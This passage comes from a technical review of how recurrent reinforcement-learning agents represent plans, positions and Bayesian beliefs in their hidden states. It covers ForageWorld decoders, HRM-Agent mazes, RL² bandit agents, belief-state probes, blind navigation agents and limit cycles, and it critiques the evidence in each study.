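Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is 0.6. A decoder that reads only the present position then has an error of 0.8σ. Always guessing the starting point gives an error of σ, and guessing that the agent will stay where it is gives σ · √(2 − 2ρ), or about 0.89σ. The decoder beats both guesses because an agent far from the centre of an arena tends to come back. The same calculation works for the past, so present position alone would make it possible to decode both past and future positions, and the researchers found that both could be decoded.

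The hidden state contains the agent's present position because the researchers added a training objective that required the network to output its position relative to the start. Without this objective, the decoders predicted both past and future positions no better than chance. The agents then did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, and their movement patterns changed little. Either their behaviour depended little on the information the decoders had extracted, or the network still held that information in a form that a linear decoder could not extract. Neither possibility supports the idea that the decoders had found the plan behind the agents' behaviour.

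Sleep may also make the predictions easier. The agents slept for about 26% of their time steps and could not move while asleep. If a decoder could tell from the hidden state that an agent had just fallen asleep, it could predict the agent's next few positions without reading any plan.

The decoders for past and future positions relied on overlapping sets of units, but the overlap shrank at longer time offsets, especially in networks from which the researchers had pruned most of the weights. This is harder to explain by the agent's current position alone, because decoders that used only its current position should rely on the same units for past and future. Some units may therefore represent where the agent has been and others where it is heading. But the predictions also get weaker at longer offsets, so the decoders' weights may differ partly by chance.

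A better baseline would give the decoder the agent's current position, its last few moves, what it can see and whether it is asleep. A more demanding test would compare moments when the agent was in the same place and moving the same way but later went to different patches. If the hidden state predicted which patch the agent went to, momentum and the layout of the arena could not explain the result. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report neither this baseline nor this test.

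Even success on the second test would not show whether the agent has a plan or only a memory that makes one patch more attractive. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that an agent walking towards food might be following a planned route, deciding from moment to moment based on its memory, or using a simple heuristic. They also say these are hard to distinguish from behaviour alone. One could test for a planned route, rather than just a remembered destination, by editing the part of the hidden state that predicts the next 50 steps and seeing whether the agent takes a different way to the same patch. The researchers made no such edits.

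### Mazes with moving doors

Dang and Rawlinson (2025), in *HRM-Agent*, asked whether an agent reuses earlier computation when its surroundings change. They did not decode the future. Their agent is a version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the type of puzzle-solving network that Rodrigues and Kang examined. It has a fast module and a slow one, each with its own state, and it updates both several times before every move. It learned to navigate from reward alone.

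The agent sees the whole maze, including the goal and the doors. In one environment, four doorways connect four rooms, and one doorway is always closed. At each step, the game has a 5% chance of picking again which doorway to close. In the other environment, the walls vary between episodes, and each of five doors has a 5% chance of opening or closing at each step. At least one door therefore changes on about 23% of steps, so a journey of average length, about ten steps, rarely passes without a change.

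Dang and Rawlinson trained two variants. The "carry" variant begins each move with the final state from the previous move, while the "reset" variant begins with a random vector and so has to work out each move from scratch. Five networks of each kind learned to reach the goal in about 99% of episodes, by nearly the shortest routes. In the random mazes, the carry variant learned faster in four of the five runs.

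The researchers then measured how far the state was from its final value after each update within a move. With the carried state, this distance was smaller from the first update, and in the random mazes the state also settled faster. The distance was larger just after a door had changed. They argue that these results are expected if the state contains a path to the goal, because the old path needs only small adjustments when nothing has changed, but the agent may have to find a new one when a door closes.

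The result does show that the agent can build on earlier computation. It is much weaker evidence that this computation was a plan. Write one update as

zᵢ₊₁ = F(zᵢ, x)

where z is the state and x is the current view of the maze. Suppose that each update reduces the distance between z and its final value to at most a fraction k of what it was. After i updates, the remaining distance is at most kⁱ times the starting distance. For the reset variant, the starting distance is that between a random vector and the answer. For the carry variant, it is only the distance between the last answer and the new one, which is usually small because the agent has moved by one square. The carry variant therefore has a head start whatever the state contains.

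For example, the state might be little more than a processed picture of the maze. It would change slightly when the agent moved and more when a door closed, just as Dang and Rawlinson observed. It might also be a map of how far each square is from the goal. The agent could then step to whichever neighbouring square was closest, without storing any particular route. (Such a map might still count as a plan under the definition that Taufeeque and colleagues use, because it gives a move for every square the agent might reach.)

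Closing doors could test these explanations. If the hidden state contains a route, closing a door on that route should change the state much more than closing a door in a distant corner. If the state is a picture of the maze, both should change it by similar amounts. Dang and Rawlinson pooled all door changes, which they note would dilute the effect. Pooling also prevents this comparison.

It is also unclear how much the agent gains from reusing a plan. The reset variant reached the goal about as often, so the agent does not need to carry a plan over in these mazes. Faster settling did not save computation either, because the researchers had switched off the mechanism that lets the network stop early. They could have limited both variants to one or two updates per move and checked whether the carry variant's success rate fell less.

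The reset networks had learned to work without a carried state, so their success does not show whether the carry networks rely on theirs. Testing this would require wiping the state of a network that had trained with it, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's path channels. To test whether the state contains a route, one could place the agent where two routes are equally short and swap the states of two runs that had settled on different routes. If each agent then took the other's route, neither the picture of the maze nor the distances to the goal could explain the switch, since both would be the same in the two runs. Dang and Rawlinson did not try either intervention.

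## Bandit learners that infer their task

Simple gambling problems give researchers a standard for comparison with an agent's hidden state, because they can work out what an ideal player would keep in memory. Nobody can do that for Dota 2 or ForageWorld. In a *bandit* problem, the agent repeatedly chooses one of several slot-machine arms, each with its own unknown probability of paying out, and tries to win as much as it can in a fixed number of pulls. If the arms are independent, an ideal player only has to remember how many times each arm has won and lost. Researchers can therefore check whether a trained network's hidden state contains these counts and whether it contains anything else.

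### Learning with fixed weights

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent agents for such problems in nearly the same way, which researchers now usually call RL². It is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, which means training on many tasks so that the agent adapts to a new one through its hidden state. Training repeats these steps:

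1. The training program draws a task at random, for instance a payout probability for each arm, without showing it to the agent.
2. The agent starts with a blank hidden state and plays the task for several episodes. At each step, its inputs include its last action and the reward that followed. When one episode ends and the next begins, it keeps its hidden state.
3. The program draws a new task and resets the hidden state.

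Duan and colleagues call the whole run with one task a *trial*. In their bandits, each pull is an episode, whereas Wang and colleagues use "episode" for the whole run. Training adjusts the weights to increase total reward over a trial, so a pull that earns little now is still worthwhile if it helps the agent choose better later.

After training, the researchers freeze the weights and give the agent new tasks, so any learning within a trial must happen in the activations. The name RL² refers to these two levels of reinforcement learning, which the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state. The agent needs rewards as input to adapt. When Wang and colleagues removed this input, the agent's choices were no better than chance.

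Duan and colleagues compared their agent with the Gittins index, a method that scores each arm by its record so far plus the value of what a player could learn by pulling it again. Always pulling the arm with the highest index is the best strategy when the game goes on forever and later rewards count for less.

| Pulls | Arms | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
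| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The figures are average total rewards over 1,000 problems. RL² can do slightly better than the Gittins index in short games because it is trained for their exact length. It falls clearly behind with 50 arms and 500 pulls. But when Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy games played with the index, it did as well as the index. The hidden state can evidently hold the information this game requires, and the difficulty is learning to use it from reward alone.

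Wang and colleagues also showed how the range of training tasks affects what the agent learns. In some of their two-armed bandits, the arms are linked so that if one gives a reward with probability p, the other does so with probability 1 − p. Every pull therefore gives information about both arms. Agents trained on linked arms did better than agents trained on independent arms when tested on new linked bandits, but worse when tested on independent ones. The assumption that the arms are linked must be in the weights, since the hidden state starts blank in every trial.

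### The ideal belief

Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, describe this setting as acting under uncertainty about a hidden task. Call the task w. Leaving aside where the agent starts, the probability of w given everything that has happened so far is

p(w | history) ∝ p(w) · ∏ₜ P(rₜ, xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ, w)

Here p(w) is how often training produces task w, and each factor of the product is the probability that action a in situation x would lead to the observed reward and next situation if the task were w. The formula omits the probability of choosing the action because the agent has to choose without knowing w, so only the outcomes of its choices are evidence about the task.

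This distribution is the agent's belief state. Humplik and colleagues explain that an ideal agent can base every decision on its current situation and its belief state, because the belief state is a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps all the useful information from the past. They add that many tasks do not require the full belief state.

In a bandit the calculation is simple. Suppose that before any pulls, every payout probability p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After W wins and L losses, the belief about that arm is proportional to

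p^W · (1 − p)^L

This is the Beta(W + 1, L + 1) distribution, whose mean is (W + 1)/(W + L + 2). For an arm with three wins and one loss, the belief is Beta(4,2), with a mean of 4/6, or about 0.67. For an arm the agent has never tried, the belief is still Beta(1,1), with a mean of 0.5.

If only one pull remains, the agent should choose the arm at 0.67. With more pulls left, the untried arm becomes more attractive, because the agent can keep pulling it if it turns out to be good and switch back if not. Suppose for simplicity that the agent knows the first arm yields a reward exactly two thirds of the time. Working backwards from the last pull shows that it should then try the other arm only if at least eight pulls remain. The best action therefore depends on the remaining time as well as the agent's belief about the arms, and Wang and colleagues gave their bandit agents the current step number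 as an input.

Nobody programs this calculation into an RL² agent. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why training should nevertheless lead to it. Take all the training trials in which an arm has just won three of its first four pulls. The arm's true payout probability differs between these trials, and its distribution across them is exactly Beta(4,2), so the next pull wins in two thirds of them. If a network predicts a win with probability π, its average loss on these trials is

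−⅔ · log π − ⅓ · log(1 − π)

which is lowest at π = ⅔. A network that just learns to predict well will thus give the Bayesian answer. Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to agents that choose actions, and also argue that the network's memory should keep track of the sufficient statistics. The argument describes a network that training has fully optimized, so researchers still had to find out how close real networks come.

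### An agent that is told the task

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested the idea by comparing an ordinary RL² agent with one they called RL¹. They wiped RL¹'s hidden state after every episode but added the identity of the task to its observations from the second episode onwards. They reasoned that if the two agents behave alike, what the RL² agent carries between episodes must be a belief about the task.

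The bandit has only two possible tasks. Either the left arm always gives a reward of 1 and the right arm gives 0, or the reverse. Each trial has ten pulls. Both agents chose an arm at random on the first pull and the correct arm on the other nine, for an average reward of 9.5 per trial. In another test, the goal was at the left or right end of a corridor, and each trial had two episodes. Both agents searched for the goal in the first episode and went straight to it in the second, and both averaged 15.5 steps.

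Matching behaviour proves little here, because 9.5 is the best possible score and any agent that plays perfectly will get it. Even an agent with no hidden state could do so. The network receives its last action and reward as inputs, so it can choose the same arm again after a reward and switch otherwise. The corridor may have a similar shortcut. If the last action was still among the agent's inputs when the second episode began, the agent could go straight to the goal by continuing in the direction of its last move and turning round only at an empty end.

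If the RL² agent does use its hidden state, that state could hold a belief that the goal is on the left, a record of where the agent found the reward, or a plan to walk left. All three would produce the same steps, and Alver and Precup did not examine the hidden state to see which it held.

Alver and Precup's account helps explain an earlier result that looked like planning. Wang and colleagues had trained an agent on a two-stage game taken from neuroscience. Action A usually leads to room 1 and occasionally to room 2, and action B does the opposite. In each trial, one room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose the agent takes B, lands in room 1 by chance and gets a reward. An agent that just repeats rewarded actions would take B again, but Wang and colleagues' agent tended to switch to A, which is more likely to lead back to room 1. Neuroscientists usually interpret such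 switching as a sign of planning with a model of the game, although this agent was trained with a model-free method. Alver and Precup say the switching is to be expected, because updating a belief correctly requires some model of how the game works.

But the agent could behave this way without looking ahead when it chooses. The layout of the game never changes, so A is the right choice whenever room 1 is probably the better one. The weights can store this rule, so the hidden state only needs to hold which room is probably better. Wang and colleagues caution that other interpretations of the behaviour are possible.

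### Comparing agents as state machines

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compares what happens inside agents by treating them as state machines. At each step, a state machine uses its state s and a new input x to compute its next state, g(x, s), and an output, f(x, s). A recurrent network with fixed weights is a state machine whose state is the network's hidden state. An ideal bandit player is also a state machine. Its state is the number of wins and losses for each arm, g adds the latest result to these counts, and f picks the arm with the highest Gittins index.

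Machine M *simulates* machine N if there is a translation φ from N's states into M's states that always preserves what happens next. Translating a state of N and then updating it in M must give the same result as updating it in N and then translating, and both machines must produce the same output throughout:

φ(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, φ(s))

f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, φ(s))

If each machine simulates the other, they perform the same computation in different notation.

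Real networks satisfy these conditions only approximately. Mikulik and colleagues therefore gave both agents the same inputs, trained a small neural network to translate between their states, and measured two errors on new trials. The *state error* is the distance between the translated state and the other agent's actual state. The *output error* is the difference between the original agent's behaviour and the other agent's behaviour from the translated state.

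The researchers used 14 tasks for which they could compute the ideal solution. In ten of them, the agent predicts the next item in a random sequence, such as a series of coin flips with an unknown bias. The other four are bandits with two arms. Each task lasts 20 steps. The researchers trained ten agents on each task. The agents were LSTMs with 64 numbers in their hidden state for the prediction tasks and 512 for the bandits.

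The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. For prediction tasks, the researchers compared the probabilities the two agents gave. For bandits, where several choices can be equally good, they compared rewards. In the illustrated examples, the networks kept playing well for ten steps beyond the length of their training trials.

The internal comparison was less symmetrical. Translating the network's states into the ideal agent's states produced almost negligible errors in most tasks, so the ideal agent simulates the network. Translating the ideal agent's states into the network's often produced substantial output error, so the network does not always simulate the ideal agent accurately.

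Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the network stores more than it needs. The coin flips heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads both contain two heads and one tail, so they leave the ideal agent in the same state, but they may leave the network in different states. Translating from the network to the ideal agent is still easy, because φ can send both network states to the same pair of counts. In the other direction, φ would have to send one pair of counts to two different network states, which no function can do. The network would then hold something between a belief and a record of the past, and nothing in its training penalizes it for storing the order of the flips.

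The researchers also tested this direction with an intervention. They translated the ideal agent's state, put the result into the network and observed the network's output. They set only the directions along which the hidden state varies most (two to four, depending on the task) and left the others at their average values. In the trained bandit agents, the chosen directions accounted for 90% to 97% of the variation. The others could still influence the network's choices despite varying little, so overwriting them may have caused some of the output error. Extra memory is a plausible explanation, but the output error alone does not prove it.

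### What an untrained network contains

As a control, Mikulik and colleagues also applied their method to untrained networks with random weights. Surprisingly, in the bandit tasks, they could translate the states of these networks into the ideal belief with a low state error, often about as low as after training.

They suspect what they call a reservoir effect. A large random network is likely to end up in a different state after every different sequence of inputs, so its hidden state is in effect a scrambled record of them. With two arms that each give a win or a loss, each pull has four possible outcomes, so there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible histories of 20 pulls. An ideal player needs to distinguish only 1,771 combinations of win and loss counts for the two arms at that point. If the hidden state separates the histories, a sufficiently powerful translator can learn to sort them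 into those combinations, computing the counts itself from a history that the network only stored.

Engineers have long used this effect. In reservoir computing, as *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) explains, they leave a recurrent network at its random starting weights and train only a model that reads its activations. A linear probe is less powerful than the small neural networks that Mikulik and colleagues used, but it can have the same problem, because the number of wins is a sum over past inputs and the probe can add up whatever traces of those inputs a random network retains.

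So even if a probe can read the correct belief from a trained agent, training may not have put that information there. Shuffling the labels does not rule this out. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), for example, compares its probes with probes trained on shuffled and random beliefs, which is a good way to check that a probe has not just fitted noise. But a random network that retains its inputs would pass the same check, because its states contain information about the correct belief.

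Running the same probe on an untrained network is a better control. Examining what the network does with the information helps even more. In bandits, an untrained network's states could be translated into counts, but its choices were bad. How the state changes over time is also informative. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, by Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), reports that the states of some untrained recurrent networks partly resembled beliefs and even allowed accurate estimates of future reward, but that only the states of trained networks changed over time as beliefs should.

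### Playing well without a compact belief

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, asked whether a different training objective would bring a network closer to the ideal belief. They compared two agents. In both, a recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a narrow layer of 4 to 16 numbers, called the bottleneck, which the agent uses to choose its actions.

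Training from reward adjusts the whole conventional RL² agent, but only the part of the predictive agent that chooses actions. The predictive agent's recurrent layer and bottleneck learn to predict the next observation and reward, with a penalty on how much the bottleneck's contents change from one step to the next.

The table shows the state error, multiplied by 100, when Kuo and colleagues translated the ideal belief into each agent's state. A lower number means a closer match. Extra memory in an agent's state raises the error in this direction of translation.

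| Task | Bottleneck, conventional | Bottleneck, predictive | Recurrent layer, conventional | Recurrent layer, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.4 | 0.8 | 11.4 | 21.4 |
| Moving tiger, 70% accurate hints | 7.1 | 2.3 | 35.4 | 20.7 |
| Oracle bandit | 51.3 | 2.3 | 53.7 | 39.3 |
| Latent goal cart | 30.5 | 13.2 | 36.0 | 32.8 |

In the two-armed bandit, both agents won nearly as much as an ideal player, although the conventional agent's bottleneck was much further from the ideal belief. An agent can therefore act almost optimally without a compact belief state. Both bottlenecks had the same number of units, so their size does not explain the difference.

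However, the improvement is in the bottleneck, whereas the recurrent layer carries the agent's state from one step to the next. The recurrent layer's errors remained large for both agents, and in the two-armed bandit the predictive agent's recurrent layer was even further from the ideal than the conventional agent's. Prediction produced a compact belief that the network recomputes at each step from a less compact hidden state.

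Kuo and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to prediction. The penalty on changes also seems to matter, since removing it made the bottleneck match the ideal belief less well on most tasks. In the oracle bandit, the output error after implanting ideal beliefs rose from about 3 to 59 (on the same scale) without the penalty.

The two agents' behaviour differed most clearly on the oracle bandit, which has eleven arms and lasts six pulls. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, gives a tenth of the best arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is best. The oracle's average reward of 0.55 is the lowest of any arm. However, pulling it once and then the best arm five times yields a total of 25.55 on average, ignoring discounting, whereas searching through the ten arms without it yields 14.4.

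The predictive agent learned the ideal strategy. The conventional agent learned to consult the oracle first but did not use the answer consistently, although the answer seems to have reached its hidden state. When Kuo and colleagues translated in the other direction, from the agent to the ideal belief, the state error averaged 0.5 from the conventional agent's recurrent layer, compared with 6.5 from its bottleneck. These errors varied widely between training runs, and the untrained networks show that a low error of this kind is weak evidence. Still, the pattern suggests that the agent stored which arm was best and then partly lost this information on the way to its choice.

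The conventional method can solve a very similar problem. Wang and colleagues had earlier trained an RL² agent on a version with five pulls, and it learned to pull the informative arm and then use the information it gained. They had given the reward as a *one-hot* code, in which each possible value has its own input unit. Kuo and colleagues gave it as a single number, so the network had to learn to distinguish 0.3 from 0.4. Their conventional agent therefore seems to have failed more because it didn't learn a usable representation of that information than because it couldn't explore.

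Kuo and colleagues also argue that a better belief helps an agent adapt to new conditions. Their evidence includes a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, gains 10 for finding the treasure, and can give up 1 for a hint about where the tiger is. They trained agents on a harder version, in which the tiger sometimes moves, with hints that were right 70% of the time, then tested them with hints that were right 80% of the time. The predictive agent averaged −15.9 and the conventional agent −25.6. But only the predictive agent had come close to ideal play with the 70% hints, so the conventional agent may have done worse in the test simply because it had never mastered the game.

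Lambrechts and colleagues found that training from reward alone can also remove useless information from a hidden state. Their tests included variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, but which the agent could observe with some noise. In the maze task, the hidden state kept losing information about these variables and gaining information about the useful ones long after the agent had reached the best possible score. This is harder to attribute to a reservoir effect, because the content of the hidden state changed during training.

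The forgetting was only partial, though. With four distractions, the hidden state still held more information about them than about the variables that mattered, because there was much more to know about the distractions. The measure Lambrechts and colleagues used also cannot detect the clutter that Mikulik and colleagues describe, since a full record of the past contains as much information about the belief as the belief itself.

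The latent goal cart is the closest of these tasks to the maze versions of RL². A cart moves along a track, and its hidden goal is at either +1 or −1. At each step the agent chooses a speed, observes its position x and receives a reward r, which is minus its distance from the goal plus random noise. The ideal belief is a single number b, the probability that the goal is at +1. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the cart is between the two possible goals, each reward changes the log odds, log(b/(1 − b)), by

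2x(r + 1)/σ²

At the centre of the track (x = 0), the two possible goals are equally far away, so the cart has to move before it can learn from the reward which goal is correct. Rewards received further from the centre are stronger evidence.

Both agents reached nearly ideal rewards in this task and differed only in their representations. The predictive agent's bottleneck was closer to the ideal belief, but its error of 13.2 was still much larger than in the other tasks. The hidden state only has to contain the goal's location, as in Bakker's corridor.

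## Navigation agents that remember where the goal is

Unlike the targets in Sokoban, which are always in view, the goal in a maze may be behind a wall or too far away to see. If its location changes with each new maze, the weights cannot store it, so an agent that has to return to a goal it has found relies on its hidden state, as Bakker's agent did in the corridor. But a maze allows more ways of remembering than a corridor with two ends. The agent could store the goal's location, the moves that led there, or a map of the walls and passages, any of which might get it back to the goal.

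### Blind agents in real houses

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied agents that navigate to a goal in 3D copies of real houses. At each step, the agents receive the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, all relative to where they started. They have no camera or touch sensor, so they can detect a wall only by trying to step forward and not moving as expected. An agent can step forward 25 cm, turn by 10 degrees or stop, and it has 2,000 steps in which to stop within 20 cm of the goal. The network is a three-layer LSTM with 3,072 numbers in its hidden state.

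The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never been in. Their average path efficiency was 62.9%. Efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, and failed trips count as zero. When the researchers limited the agents' memory to the current observation, the agents almost never succeeded, even though that observation included the goal's coordinates. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

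An agent can also store the layout of a house in its weights if the layout never changes. When Wijmans and colleagues trained agents in a single house with fixed coordinates, the agents took nearly the shortest possible paths there but failed every time in other houses.

To find out what the hidden state contained, the researchers waited until an agent had reached its goal, then copied its final hidden state into a second agent. The second agent had the same design, but they had trained it separately to start with a hidden state copied in this way. They sent it from the same start to the same goal, and its average efficiency was 85.0%.

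The transplanted memory accounted for only part of the rise from 62.9%. Second agents that began with a blank state already scored about 72%, so the memory added about 13 points. The blank-state agents scored higher than the first agent partly because the researchers left out trips on which the first agent had failed, which by itself would raise the first agent's figure to about 66%. As a further control, the researchers moved an untrained network along the first agent's path and transplanted the network's final state, which helped no more than a blank one.

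The memory was just as useful when the second agent had to walk from the goal back to the start. This is evidence against the memory being a stored list of moves, since a list for the outward trip would not work in reverse. The second agent also departed from the first agent's path. In a hand-labelled sample, 62% of the first agents' trips included at least one detour that looped back on itself, and these detours took about 100 steps on average. The second agents mostly skipped them. They also crossed places where the first agent had never been, for instance by cutting diagonally across a room whose walls the first agent had followed.

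Wijmans and colleagues then trained a decoder to use the agent's final hidden state to draw the floor plan around its path. The overlap with the real plan averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network moved along the same path. But when they repeated this with agents that had a depth camera, the untrained network scored slightly higher on the same measure (42.9% against 40.1%), while another measure favoured the trained one. They suspect that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution, and an agent with a camera can look at the walls again instead of remembering them.

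The researchers also tried to decode the agent's past and future positions from its hidden state. For positions 100 steps in the past, their decoder was off by 1.0 m on average, compared with 3.2 m for a decoder given the hidden state from an unrelated trip. For future positions, it beat this baseline at short range, such as ten steps ahead, but not at long range. In ForageWorld, by contrast, decoders could predict both past and future positions. The researchers point out that a blind agent often has to turn back at unexpected walls, and that it would not have taken such a path if it had known about them. Its hidden state seems to contain a good deal of information about where it has been, but little about any long-range plan.

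These agents remember the layout of the house, or enough of it to find shortcuts, but they receive the goal again with every observation. In one variant, the researchers blanked the second agent's position and heading inputs, and it still often completed trips of up to 5 m. They describe this agent as having no external information but list only position and heading as blanked, so it is unclear whether it also had to remember the goal.

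### An agent that imagines routes to a hidden goal

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes an agent that receives its own position and the positions of all the walls, but not the position of the goal. The maze is a 4×4 grid in which an agent that walks off one side reappears on the other. An episode lasts 20 simulated seconds, and each move takes 0.4 seconds. When the agent reaches the goal, it gets a reward and jumps to a random square, from which it can return to the goal for another reward. Its hidden state of 100 gated recurrent units starts blank in each episode and persists across these jumps, much as in RL².

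Trained agents explored until they found the goal, then returned to it by nearly the shortest paths. Each return started from a random square, so repeating the previous moves would usually have failed. The hidden state must therefore have held the goal's location, or something equivalent, such as the right move from every square. This is better evidence for a remembered location than Bakker's corridor, where one bit could stand for either the goal's location or the turn towards it.

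However, Jensen and colleagues also trained the network to predict the goal's location from its hidden state, so the experiment does not show whether researchers could have read out the location so directly if the network had been trained on reward alone.

They trained this prediction because the agent uses it to plan. Instead of moving, the agent can spend 0.12 seconds on a *rollout*, an imagined walk through the maze:

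1. The agent takes the location that it currently predicts as most likely for the goal, and keeps it fixed during the rollout.
2. The network draws a move from its own policy, and a learned model predicts the square to which this move would lead. The network then processes the observation it would receive there and draws the next move.
3. The rollout ends when the imagined walk reaches the imagined goal, or after eight moves.
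4. The agent goes back to its real position and to the hidden state it had before the rollout. As an extra input, it receives the list of imagined moves and one bit that indicates whether they reached the goal.

This input changes the hidden state, and therefore the probabilities of the agent's next moves, while the weights stay fixed. After training, about 30% of the agent's updates were rollouts. The agent learned when to use rollouts and how to respond to them, but the researchers supplied the rollout procedure itself, so this agent is not model-free in the way the Sokoban agent is.

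The design makes it possible to test whether extra thinking helps by revising the plan or by giving the network more passes. The two are hard to separate in Sokoban, where extra thinking steps do both. Jensen and colleagues made the agent perform a set number of rollouts just after it first found the goal, then let it walk back to the goal without any more. The more rollouts it had performed, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed. When they ran the network for the same number of updates but set the rollout inputs to zero, the benefit was much smaller, so most of the improvement came from the content of the rollouts.

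Another test kept the maze, the agent's position and its hidden state the same, and sampled rollouts until there was one that reached the goal and one that did not. The successful rollout made the agent more likely to take the first imagined move, and the unsuccessful one made it less likely. This is planning by Bush and colleagues' definition, because the agent forms a sequence of moves, predicts where it would lead and changes its behaviour accordingly. The hidden state supplies the goal's location, while the tendency to favour moves that lead there comes from the weights, which are the same in every maze.

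The networks gradually used fewer rollouts over training, as expected from Hanna and Corrado's account of why a well-trained agent should stop thinking. Smaller networks often used more rollouts than larger ones.

Jensen and colleagues meant the agent as a model of the brain, in which the recurrent network represents the prefrontal cortex and the rollouts represent hippocampal *replays*, bursts of activity that trace a path while an animal stands still. The agent tended to perform rollouts where 94 human players of the same game paused for longer, but the correlation was only 0.19, and 0.07 after allowing for the distance to the goal. In recordings from rats, the animal's next move matched the first step of a replay 62% of the time if the replay reached the goal and 40% if it did not. The rat may already have been inclined to go that way before the replay, and the researchers could rule this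 out only in the artificial agent.

### A separate place for each future step

A follow-up, *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, proposes that a network could hold a whole route at once. One group of neurons represents where the agent will be after one move, another where it will be after two moves, and so on. Connections between consecutive groups link adjoining squares, so activity for a square at one step supports activity for the adjoining squares at the next. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, stores a direction for each square and represents the timing of its moves only roughly.

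The researchers built such a network by hand and also trained ordinary recurrent networks to see whether they would learn the same solution. The training was supervised, with the best moves as labels. In the hardest task, every square of a 4×4 maze had a different reward at each of six future time steps, and the network received all the rewards in advance. Decoders could read the upcoming squares from its hidden state, separately for each step, and the connections between the groups resembled the layout of the maze.

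In a maze with two good routes, the researchers pushed the activity for one future step towards a square on the second-best route. A weak push had no lasting effect, but a strong one switched the represented route, including the steps they had not pushed directly. The network returned to the better route once the push ended. The Sokoban agent also went back to a shorter route when researchers stopped editing its plan.

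Networks trained on an easier version of the task, with a single fixed goal, did not reliably form these separate representations of future steps. An agent can evidently reach a known goal without planning the whole route in advance, so finding a goal location in a hidden state does not guarantee that the state also contains a plan.

One of the reviews published with *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* raises a more basic objection. The network receives the reward for each place and time as an input, and the reviewer suspects that this input already contains most of the planning. This objection seems too strong for the hardest task, where the network still had to weigh an early reward against later ones and find a connected path. But because the networks were given the rewards, they did not have to discover or remember a goal from experience. Another reviewer doubts that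 the scheme would work well over more than a few steps.

### Finding the way with a small window

Li and colleagues trained agents that must discover both the goal and the walls. Their mazes are 10×10 grids in which each square has a 30% chance of being an obstacle, and the agent sees only the 3×3 squares around it. The inputs described in the paper do not include the goal's location, the agent's coordinates or the reward. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to its starting square but keeps its hidden state, so it can use what it learned on earlier trips.

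They trained these agents with evolution strategies, which try many random variations of the weights and shift the weights towards the ones that do best. The score was the length of the path in the last completed episode, so a long search at the beginning did not hurt the score if it led to a short path at the end. They ran similar experiments on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. In these experiments, the agents saw the screen and played the same level two to five times in a row. They trained these agents with PPO, a common actor-critic method.

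The three kinds of maze agent need different things from their memory:

| | Blind agent in houses | Agent with rollouts | Agent with a 3×3 window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal's location | In every observation | Hidden until found | Hidden until found |
| Walls | Hidden | In every observation | Visible only nearby |
| Start of the later trip | The old start or the old goal | A random square | The old start |
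| Could a fixed list of moves be enough? | Only from the old start | No | Yes |

The last row matters for the transplant below because an agent that always starts from the same square can repeat a successful route without storing where it ends.

### Loops in the hidden state

After a few episodes in a new maze, the agent settles on a path and repeats it. Its position then traces a loop because the environment returns it to the start each episode. Li and colleagues found that the hidden state also traces a closed loop, even though it is not reset between episodes and could in principle drift. For the loops they analysed in detail, the hidden state at the start and end of a cycle differed by around 0.00001. Because it returns so closely to the same values, it cannot be counting episodes, and it has presumably stopped storing new information about the maze.

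They identify these loops as *limit cycles*, closed paths that nearby states approach. To test this, they ran pairs of simulations that were identical except for a tiny difference at the start, and followed the distance δ between them over K = 1,000 steps. Apart from a negligible difference in the divisor, their stability measure is

λ = (1/K) · log(δₜ₊ₖ / δₜ)

The two runs converge if λ is negative and diverge if it is positive. For example, a λ of −0.01 means the difference shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over the 1,000 steps. In mazes and in the game Jumper, λ was negative for trained networks and positive for networks with random weights.

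Li and colleagues' explanation of the loops assumes that when two hidden states receive the same observation, the update shrinks the distance between them to at most a fraction c < 1 of its previous value. Over an episode of T steps, the distance shrinks to at most cᵀ of its initial value, or about 12% when c = 0.9 and T = 20. If the same observations repeat in every episode, the state at the start of one episode determines the state at the start of the next. Because this mapping brings all states closer together by at least a fixed factor, it leaves exactly one state unchanged. The starting state approaches that one over successive episodes, so the network settles into the same sequence of hidden states in every episode.

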